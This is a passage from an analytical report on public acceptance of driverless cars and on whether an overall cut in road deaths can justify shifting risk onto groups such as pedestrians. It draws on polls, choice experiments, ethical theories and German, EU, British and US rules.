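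Shariff and colleagues call the remaining reluctance algorithm aversion, and cite research that also found it in medical diagnosis. They describe a 2003 experiment by Koehler and Gershoff that may help explain it. Participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. They accepted nearly twice the total risk to avoid a small chance that the vaccine itself would hurt them. People who reason this way could reject a system that halves harm because it adds a new kind of harm.

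### How much a death caused by a machine counts

Choice experiments infer what people value from the options they pick. In *Death by automation* (2020), Huang, van Cranenburgh and Chorus asked 412 people recruited in The Hague and Delft to choose between transport policies for 2045. Each policy specified a change in travel time and the number of yearly deaths from ordinary cars, from technical failures of automated cars and from hacking. An earlier Dutch study had implied that people gave one death from a software bug about as much weight as four deaths from ordinary cars. *Death by automation* also found that people gave more weight to deaths caused by automated cars, but the difference was considerably smaller than public debate suggested.

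The researchers attribute part of the extra weight to the starting point. Ordinary cars killed about 600 people a year in the Netherlands and automated cars killed none, so each new death stood out. To test this, they showed about half of the respondents an expert's forecast with 130 to 230 yearly deaths from automated cars. They conclude that the extra weight will shrink as such deaths become more common. But the test was fairly weak, since only a quarter of the people who saw a forecast said they had taken it into account.

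### Wording and behavior

In July 2025, 45% of Americans told the Marist Poll that they were likely to try a self-driving taxi. About six weeks later, only 9% told YouGov that they would choose a driverless taxi over one with a human driver if cost and convenience were equal. Someone may be willing to try a robotaxi once and still prefer a human driver, so the two results are compatible.

Some of the reluctance has little to do with safety. The Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report polled 2,081 Americans in March 2026, according to hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*. Techyes reports that when the choice was between a "100 percent safe" robotaxi and a taxi with a human driver, 12% picked the robotaxi and 56% the human. With $5 off the robotaxi, the split was 19% to 48%. If respondents took "100 percent safe" literally, no crash record could win over those who chose the human driver.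 They may have doubted the safety claim or had other objections. In YouGov's May poll, 59% named job losses as a disadvantage of driverless taxis and 49% the lack of human help.

People also do things that their survey answers would rule out, as the Korean and Chinese views of ordinary road deaths show. Even an accurate poll of the whole public wouldn't predict use very well, because a taxi service needs only a willing minority. Public opinion and willingness to use a service can also move in opposite directions. In October 2026, YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reported that Americans' impression of Waymo was getting worse while more of them would consider using it.

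### Experience and safety records

People who have ridden in driverless cars are much more comfortable with them. In a February Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, described in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026), 40% of those who had taken a ride said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. But people who were already comfortable are more likely to take a ride. Offering free rides to a random half of a sample would show how much of the gap comes from experience.

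Comparing places reduces this problem, because few people choose where to live according to whether robotaxis operate there. In a 2026 San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, republished by Mass Transit, 42% called self-driving cars a good thing, 18% were negative and 39% had mixed feelings. Nationally, 31% of YouGov's respondents in May supported driverless taxis in their own town and 51% opposed them. The questions differ, and San Franciscans aren't typical Americans, so this is only weak evidence that familiarity increases support. InsideEVs reports a survey that asked women the same question inside and outside Waymo's service areas. Inside them, 56% were more worried about the safety of driverless technology than about harassment or assault by human drivers, compared with 69% elsewhere.

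Los Angeles fits this pattern less well. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that among 1,280 county residents surveyed between February and May, only 5% had used a driverless ride service, and most doubted that these services were safe.

Published safety records seem to have had little influence so far. In YouGov's May poll, 34% thought widespread use of driverless cars would increase traffic deaths and injuries, and 21% thought it would reduce them. Many respondents may never have seen Waymo's figures, or may not trust them because they come from the company. A search found no experiment that shows people a fleet's real crash record and asks what they would accept. The closest is the Korean test, in which describing a taxi as five times as safe made its risk as acceptable as a human driver's.

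### Who is harmed

Most of these studies ask people only whether they would ride in a driverless car, but YouGov also asked how safe they would feel on foot, and found distrust there too. Only 29% would feel safe as a passenger in a driverless car, compared with 81% in a car driven by a person. Only 27% would feel safe walking in a city with driverless cars, compared with 65% in a city without them.

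Other studies ask people to choose who dies in an unavoidable crash. Bonnefon's team ran six such surveys of 1,928 Americans in 2015, according to Science News. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, people hoped others would buy cars that sacrifice their passengers for the greater good, but preferred to ride in cars that protect passengers at all costs.

Healthcare Economist (2024) quotes a study by Habla and colleagues in which the average respondent valued the lives of passengers and pedestrians equally at the margin. Passengers counted for less when the pedestrians were children, and for more when the pedestrians had broken a social norm. But respondents wanted two to six passengers saved before they would sacrifice the first pedestrian. They may have seen harming a bystander as bad in itself, which would matter when risk is transferred from one group to another. However, the study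 is about a single crash with certain deaths, not rates of harm.

The nearest evidence on groups that are already worse off comes from American surveys about free rides to court. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) asked 144 people how to share out the rides in an imaginary place where Black residents lived farther from the courthouse. Only 19% chose the plan that kept the most people out of jail. In a larger poll for *Learning to be Fair* (2021), the vast majority would give up at least some of that benefit to provide more rides to Black clients. These results suggest that many Americans care about how help is shared as well as the total benefit, though they may judge the sharing of harm differently.

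None of these studies includes a choice between equal and unequal reductions in harm from AI. Researchers could offer that choice using the invented example at the start of this report, and vary whether group B is described as pedestrians, children or wheelchair users to see whether the answers change. About 390 people per version would be enough to detect a difference between 50% and 60% choosing equal gains. In *Managing social risks*, Rohde and Rohde (2015) used a similar design in a laboratory. Participants acted as social planners and chose how to spread risks over groups, with real incentives.

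The poll results would have to be broken down by group, because they are averages as well. If group A were 90% of the population and group B the other 10%, and 80% of group A but only 20% of group B accepted a system, the poll would show 74% acceptance. In a poll the size of YouGov's, a group that made up 5% of the population would have about 56 respondents, so its result would have a margin of error of at least 13 points.

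Even a precise answer would show what level of risk people accept, not what level is justified. Liu and colleagues call the acceptable level of risk "a political matter" and say that their thresholds aren't meant for immediate use by regulators. Their surveys are good evidence that the public would object if regulators allowed cars only slightly safer than human drivers, but they are not a response to the argument that more people die while we wait for safer cars.

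## Arguments and laws on unequal harm

In their 2017 RAND report, *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made the best-known case for releasing driverless cars as soon as they reduce total harm. They argue that waiting for safer cars also leads to deaths. Most objections concern who suffers the remaining harm.

### The cost of waiting

Kalra and Groves estimated American road deaths under hundreds of possible futures and compared three policies, which released self-driving cars when they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the 10% policy could prevent thousands more deaths than the other two over 15 years, and possibly hundreds of thousands more over 30. It led to fewer deaths in nearly all of the futures in the short term and in all of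 them in the long term. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Kalra calls waiting for flawless cars a clear example of "the perfect being the enemy of the good".

An invented example shows how delaying the release of driverless cars can lead to so many more deaths. Suppose human drivers kill 40,000 people a year, and driverless cars, once released, take over another 5% of all driving each year. Their death rate is 18% below the human rate in the first year and 90% below it from the tenth, whether or not they have been released. Releasing them now prevents about 710,000 deaths over 30 years, while releasing them ten years from now prevents about 380,000. Only about 73,000 of the 330,000 additional deaths from waiting occur in the first ten years. The rest occur later, when the cars are equally safe under both policies but early release has put many more of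 them on the road.

Deaths caused by delaying driverless cars are as real as deaths caused by the cars, although nobody can tell which people the cars would have saved. The people who die because of a delay also include pedestrians and children. If the cars improve faster with more use, a delay would lead to even more deaths.

One problem is that nobody can tell in advance whether a car is 10% safer. By the RAND formula used earlier, showing a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles of driving. Regulators could instead rely on injury data and simulations, and allow the cars onto roads gradually. This problem matters less for Waymo, whose measured reductions are much larger than 10%, than for a company that publishes no mileage.

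Counting lives can also justify too much, including the release of cars that are more dangerous at first. Suppose the cars in the example doubled the risk of death for their first five years and then performed as before. They would kill about 30,000 extra people, but early release would still save a net total of about 290,000 lives. Kalra and Groves's policy rules this out by requiring the cars to be safer from the start, but that requirement doesn't follow from counting lives. Koopman and Widen describe such a release as a transfer of risk from future road users to present ones. They also ask how much to discount a distant benefit that may never arrive.

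Public anger could also cancel most of the gain from early release. In the example, if a scandal in the second year kept the cars off the road until the end of the tenth, early release would save hardly more lives than waiting. Koopman and Widen think focusing too narrowly on net risk will probably make the public trust the industry less, and the collapse of Cruise after one crash suggests this is a real danger. But predicting that people will object doesn't show that they would be right to.

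A low threshold for release also gives groups very little protection. If total deaths fall by 10%, deaths could still rise in any group that used to suffer less than 90% of them.

### Lives saved in one group and lost in another

Koopman and Widen call a positive risk balance, meaning less total harm than human drivers cause, necessary but insufficient. In their deliberately extreme example, road deaths halve but every remaining victim is a child at a school bus. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* gives a similar example, in which American road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all the remaining victims are children hit on school-zone crosswalks by speeding cars that ran a red light.

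These examples combine two objections, that a group of children is worse off than before and that the cars are breaking basic traffic laws. Koopman and Widen separate the two in another example, in which pedestrian deaths fall by 90% but every remaining death happens because a driverless car rolled through a stop sign. Pedestrians as a group are much safer, so there may be no risk transfer. The deaths are still objectionable because the company could presumably prevent them by making its cars stop at stop signs.

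The law treats human drivers much the same way. Koopman and Widen point out that a person who has saved a thousand lives still has no right to kill one, and that 40 years of perfect driving don't excuse running a red light while drunk. A court may consider someone's record when setting the penalty, but not when deciding fault. Koopman and Widen argue that a low average crash rate shouldn't excuse a negligent computer driver either.

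*Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) gives a more realistic example. A driverless car that "kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 additional pedestrians" saves 900 lives overall, but Goodall thinks this may not be acceptable. How bad the trade is for pedestrians depends on how many were dying before, which the example doesn't specify. The 100 additional deaths would raise their risk by less than 2% if human drivers had been killing 6,000 pedestrians, but would double it if they had been killing 100.

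### Why it might matter who dies

The case for accepting Goodall's trade is that everyone's life counts equally. Rejecting it means letting 1,000 passengers die to save 100 pedestrians, which treats each pedestrian's life as worth ten passengers' lives. Most people are pedestrians at some times and passengers at others, so the trade could make nearly everyone safer.

This doesn't help people who never ride in cars. Suppose 90 million people ride in cars and also walk, and another 10 million never ride in cars and each walk three times as much. All 1,000 people saved are riders. If the 100 extra deaths fall in proportion to walking, 75 of them are riders and 25 are non-riders. Each rider's yearly risk of death falls by about 10 in a million, and each non-rider's rises by 2.5 in a million. Non-riders bear extra risk without any benefit, an unfairness made clear by Hansson's distinction between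 people exposed to a risk and people who benefit from it.

Contractualism, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a rule. It compares people's complaints one by one instead of adding them up. Even so, it might not favor the non-riders here. A non-rider can complain about an extra risk of 2.5 in a million, but if a regulator blocked the cars, a rider could complain about missing a risk reduction four times as large.

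The non-riders have a much stronger complaint if the company could easily remove their extra risk. If the cars only had to slow down near crosswalks, each rider would lose perhaps a minute per trip, and it would be hard to defend putting someone's life at risk to save that minute. Judging complaints after the deaths changes the comparison again, because a dead pedestrian and a dead passenger have suffered the same loss. Contractualists disagree about whether the number of deaths on each side should then decide the matter.

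Prioritarianism gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. A pedestrian's death would have to count more than ten times as much as a passenger's to make Goodall's trade unacceptable. By Goodall's figures for the US, pedestrians die about 52 times as often as car occupants per mile traveled, and six times as often per hour. But facing more danger on the road doesn't make someone worse off in life as a whole, and many pedestrians are richer than many passengers.

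Many people also think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. On this view, a company whose robotaxis kill 100 pedestrians can't justify those deaths by the 1,000 passengers it saved. The objection is weaker here than in medicine, where a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others, because a robotaxi usually replaces a human driver who was already endangering pedestrians. It is stronger when robotaxis add trips that nobody would otherwise have made, or endanger people whom human drivers rarely hit.

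Companies also choose how their cars distribute risk. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* describes a patent for a car that moves closer to the small car when driving between it and a large truck, presumably because hitting the small car would do less harm overall. Over millions of miles, this would give drivers of small cars slightly more crashes than truck drivers, "without anyone's consent". Keeping a longer distance behind heavy vehicles could have a similar effect. If poorer people tend to own the small, cheap cars, a policy meant only to reduce total harm would disadvantage them.

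Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, tested such choices in 683 simulated traffic scenes. They compared software that considers only the risk to its own car with software that considers everyone's risk. Considering everyone's risk raised the risk to the driverless car by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. Software that considered only the other road users did worst overall, because it put its own car in too much danger. The simulated road users didn't react to the car, so the exact figures may not carry over to real streets. Still, a small increase in risk for passengers, who chose the ride, may bring a larger reduction in risk for people who didn't.

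### A rule that no group may be worse off

A rule forbidding any system that makes any group worse off would prevent risk transfer, but taken literally it would also forbid almost any change to traffic, including a new traffic light. Ten yes-or-no traits, such as being over 75, using a wheelchair or working on the road, define 59,048 groups if each trait can be present, absent or ignored, and almost any change will slightly raise the risk to some of them.

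Some groups would also appear worse off by chance. Suppose that human drivers injure an average of five people in each of 1,000 groups, and that a driverless fleet halves the risk to every group. About 42 groups would still have six or more injuries. Under a strict rule, a regulator looking at raw counts would ban a fleet that had lowered the risk to every group.

The rule also treats the present distribution of risk as fair. It would reject the hypothetical car described earlier, which was equally dangerous to everyone, because children near schools would lose the advantage that human drivers give them. That may be right in this case, since drivers slow down near schools for good reason. But the same rule would protect any advantage a group already has, such as drivers yielding more readily to white pedestrians. It would also allow a car that yields less readily to Black pedestrians, as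 long as human drivers are just as bad.

A veto can also lead to more deaths in other vulnerable groups. Waymo's cars were in 8 injury crashes with motorcyclists, compared with the 43 expected of human drivers. If they had been in 47, banning them would have spared motorcyclists four injury crashes but, by Waymo's figures, led to 142 more with pedestrians and cyclists.

Instead of banning the cars, a regulator could restrict when and where they drive, as the Austin school district tried to do by asking Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. Keeping the cars off roads near schools for two hours a day gives up much less of the benefit than a ban does.

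### Less strict rules that could work

The simplest fix is to name the groups in advance. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are obvious choices because they can be identified in police data. Children, older people, disabled people and road workers also belong on the list for the reasons given at the start of this report, although their risk is harder to measure. A fixed list prevents critics from searching for a harmed group after the fact and companies from choosing the groups that make them look good. Since any list will miss someone, the regulator needs a way to add groups when investigators find a new problem.

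A tolerated margin would stop trivial or chance differences from blocking a good system. The regulator also has to decide who must prove what. If 43 motorcyclist crashes were expected, a count of 39 or fewer would be enough to show, with the usual confidence, that the risk to motorcyclists had risen by no more than 25%. Showing that the risk had risen at all would take 57 or more. A count from 40 to 56 would prove neither.

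In that range, the company fails if it has to prove safety but carries on if the regulator has to prove harm. I think the fairest compromise is to require companies to prove safety for large groups before they expand, and to use warning signs that occur more often, such as illegal passes of school buses, for small groups.

Compensation could make a remaining risk transfer less unfair. *Away from Trolley Problems* gives the $9.4 million that the US transportation department recommended spending to prevent one death. At that value, the risk transfer in the first section's table brings group A benefits worth $470 million and group B harm worth $47 million, so A could compensate B ten times over. But this doesn't help B unless someone makes A pay. The figure is also a guide to spending on safety, and paying it doesn't give anyone the right to kill.

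Payments may also reproduce existing inequalities. Koopman and Widen mention the argument that people in historically disadvantaged areas are likely to be paid less than others when a test vehicle hurts them. If payments depend on lost earnings, a company pays less for injuring a poor person than a rich one, so it has less reason to be careful in poor neighborhoods. Equal payments for equal injuries would avoid this.

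The last option is a duty to repair known failures. It doesn't require anyone to measure a group's risk, because one investigation can reveal that a car misjudges school buses or drags people after a crash. It also covers the stop-sign example, which a rule about groups wouldn't. The duty needs limits, since a company could spend unlimited money on a failure that almost never happens. British safety regulators ask for risks to be as low as "reasonably practicable", which takes cost into account. A repair can also create a new failure, as Waymo's August 2025 update did, so the company has to check which groups each change might affect.

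These rules work best together because each covers cases the others miss. A duty to repair doesn't help a group whose risk has risen slightly in many different situations with no single cause. Measuring named groups could reveal that rise if the groups are large enough, but it would take far too long to reveal a rare fault like Cruise's.

### The German and European recommendations

The phrase "positive balance of risks" comes from the German Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). Under its second rule, licensing automated driving is unjustifiable unless it promises to cause less harm than human driving. The third rule allows unavoidable residual risk if the overall balance is positive. Under the sixth, introducing the technology may even be an ethical duty if it can reduce harm.

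People in the car industry often quote the positive risk balance alone, but the commission attached other conditions. Its second rule puts the protection of individuals above all other utilitarian considerations. Cars must pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, and manufacturers must keep improving cars they have already delivered, where technically possible and reasonable. In unavoidable crashes, the rules forbid offsetting victims against one another or sacrificing people who had no part in creating the risk, although programming a car to reduce the total number of injuries "may be justifiable". The commission didn't specify how much extra risk to pedestrians would outweigh a positive balance.

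The European Commission's expert group went further in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). It recommends that no category of road user, such as pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or vehicle passengers, should face more risk from automated cars than from a benchmark based on conventional driving. The requirement applies to each new model or update, so a company couldn't use a good average to hide a bad update. The group also says that benefits such as less congestion or pollution can't make up for more physical harm.

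The experts also recommend reducing existing inequalities. If cyclists suffer more than their share of deaths for the time they spend on the road, policymakers may require manufacturers to show how their cars reduce the risk to cyclists. This avoids treating today's risks as fair. The experts recommend fair compensation too, possibly through schemes that pay victims without proof of fault.

Neither set of recommendations is law. The European rule would also be hard to enforce as written, because the experts themselves say conclusive injury and death statistics may take decades. In *Ethics of automated vehicles* (2020), the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, welcomed the report but thought the experts should have taken a stronger position on the safety baseline.

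### EU and German law

European law mostly compares a car's risk with that of a careful human driver. EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of cars that can drive without a human ready to take over. Under it, a risk is unreasonable if the "overall level of risk" to occupants and other road users is higher than with a competent and careful human driver (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025, *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation*). UN Regulation 157, which covers cars whose driver must be ready to take over, has a similar definition.

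A careful driver is a stricter baseline than the average driver in Waymo's comparisons. But the word "overall" suggests that a lower risk to passengers could offset a higher risk to pedestrians, and the definition sets no separate limit on either risk. The review describes the law as of early 2025.

Nolte and colleagues find the German rules contradictory. The rules prohibit driverless cars from endangering life and limb at all in one place, but allow the ordinary risk of local traffic in another. One provision accepts cars that are about as safe as human drivers, while another calls for evidence that they are safer. Read literally, the prohibition on any danger to life and limb would ban every driverless car, for much the same reason that a literal rule against harming any group would.

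### Britain's law and draft principles

Britain has come closest to putting a rule about groups into law. The Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to the law firm CMS. It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorized vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and at making Britain's roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The Act's section on authorization did not take effect immediately.

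The transport department published a draft of the principles in June in *Automated vehicles* (2026). Under the sixth, self-driving vehicles should improve road safety "for all" and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Under the seventh, they should be considerate around people at greater risk, including pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children, older adults and disabled people. Under the tenth, any human drivers used for comparison should be unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.

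The word "disproportionate" can be read in more than one way. Elsewhere in the same document, the department says that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group's safety, which seems to ban all risk transfer, but the draft principle is weaker. In the first section's risk-transfer example, group B's risk rises by 12.5% while total deaths fall by 45%. A regulator could call the increase disproportionate because only B suffers it, or proportionate because five extra deaths are few compared with the 50 prevented. The final version would settle this if it named the groups and set a margin for each.

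The department decided against a numerical safety target and proposes to judge how the vehicle behaves instead, for example how well it anticipates hazards. Its reasons are that early fleets will be too small for reliable statistics, local crash records have gaps, and crash rates aren't known when a vehicle first applies for authorization. These are good reasons for not relying on crash rates at the start, and they apply even more to small groups. But a test of behavior can also reveal unequal treatment if it includes encounters with children, wheelchair users and people crossing away from crosswalks.

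The Act also requires the government to publish a yearly report on how authorized vehicles perform. The department hasn't yet chosen what to measure. It could require companies to report crashes and miles by location, and injuries by age, disability and type of road user, which would make the sixth principle much easier to enforce.

The consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026. In June, BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, reported that the government planned to put the final version before Parliament in 2027, depending on the outcome. The transport department also expects a new UN regulation on automated driving in early 2027, if countries adopt it. The regulation would require automated vehicles to be at least as safe as a competent and careful driver.

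### American rules

American federal regulators take a different approach. As Koopman and Widen described it in early 2024, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and cars don't need approval before they go on sale. NHTSA can demand a recall if it finds an unreasonable risk to safety. Whether a risk is unreasonable depends on the product's usefulness, how severe and likely the harm is, and whether a safer design is feasible.

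In practice, NHTSA looks at particular failures. Koopman and Widen (2024) write in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that NHTSA's decisions have not historically considered a vehicle's net risk. The school-bus recall fits this pattern, since Waymo's low overall injury rate didn't prevent it. The new investigation that NHTSA opened in November 2026 also fits.

States also regulate driverless cars. Goodall wrote in 2021 that California required test vehicles to have insurance and, in most cases, a licensed driver on board, but that no state or federal rule set a maximum crash rate. California was also responding to a particular hazard when it ordered Waymo off its freeways in November 2026.

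This approach protects a group, such as children at school buses, when the danger to them has a recognizable cause. A group whose risk rose by 20% across many ordinary situations would probably get no help, because there would be no single defect to recall.

Crash statistics also leave out some harms. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. The area also has an unusually high number of emergency calls, so this doesn't show that the cars behaved worse there. But a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine can harm someone nowhere near it, and a comparison of crashes per mile wouldn't count that harm.

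The table shows how I expect each standard to apply to Goodall's trade-off of 1,000 passengers saved for 100 extra pedestrians killed, assuming the comparison is with the human drivers that standard specifies.

| Standard | Binding? | Would it allow the trade? |
|---|---|---|
| German Ethics Commission, 2017 | No | Only if the cars already posed as little risk to pedestrians as possible |
| Bonnefon and colleagues, 2020 | No | No, because pedestrians would be at more risk |
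| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Yes | Probably, if "overall" means total risk |
| Britain's draft principles, 2026 | Not yet | Depends on the meaning of "disproportionate" |
| US federal recalls | Yes | Yes, unless the pedestrian deaths had an identifiable defect in common |
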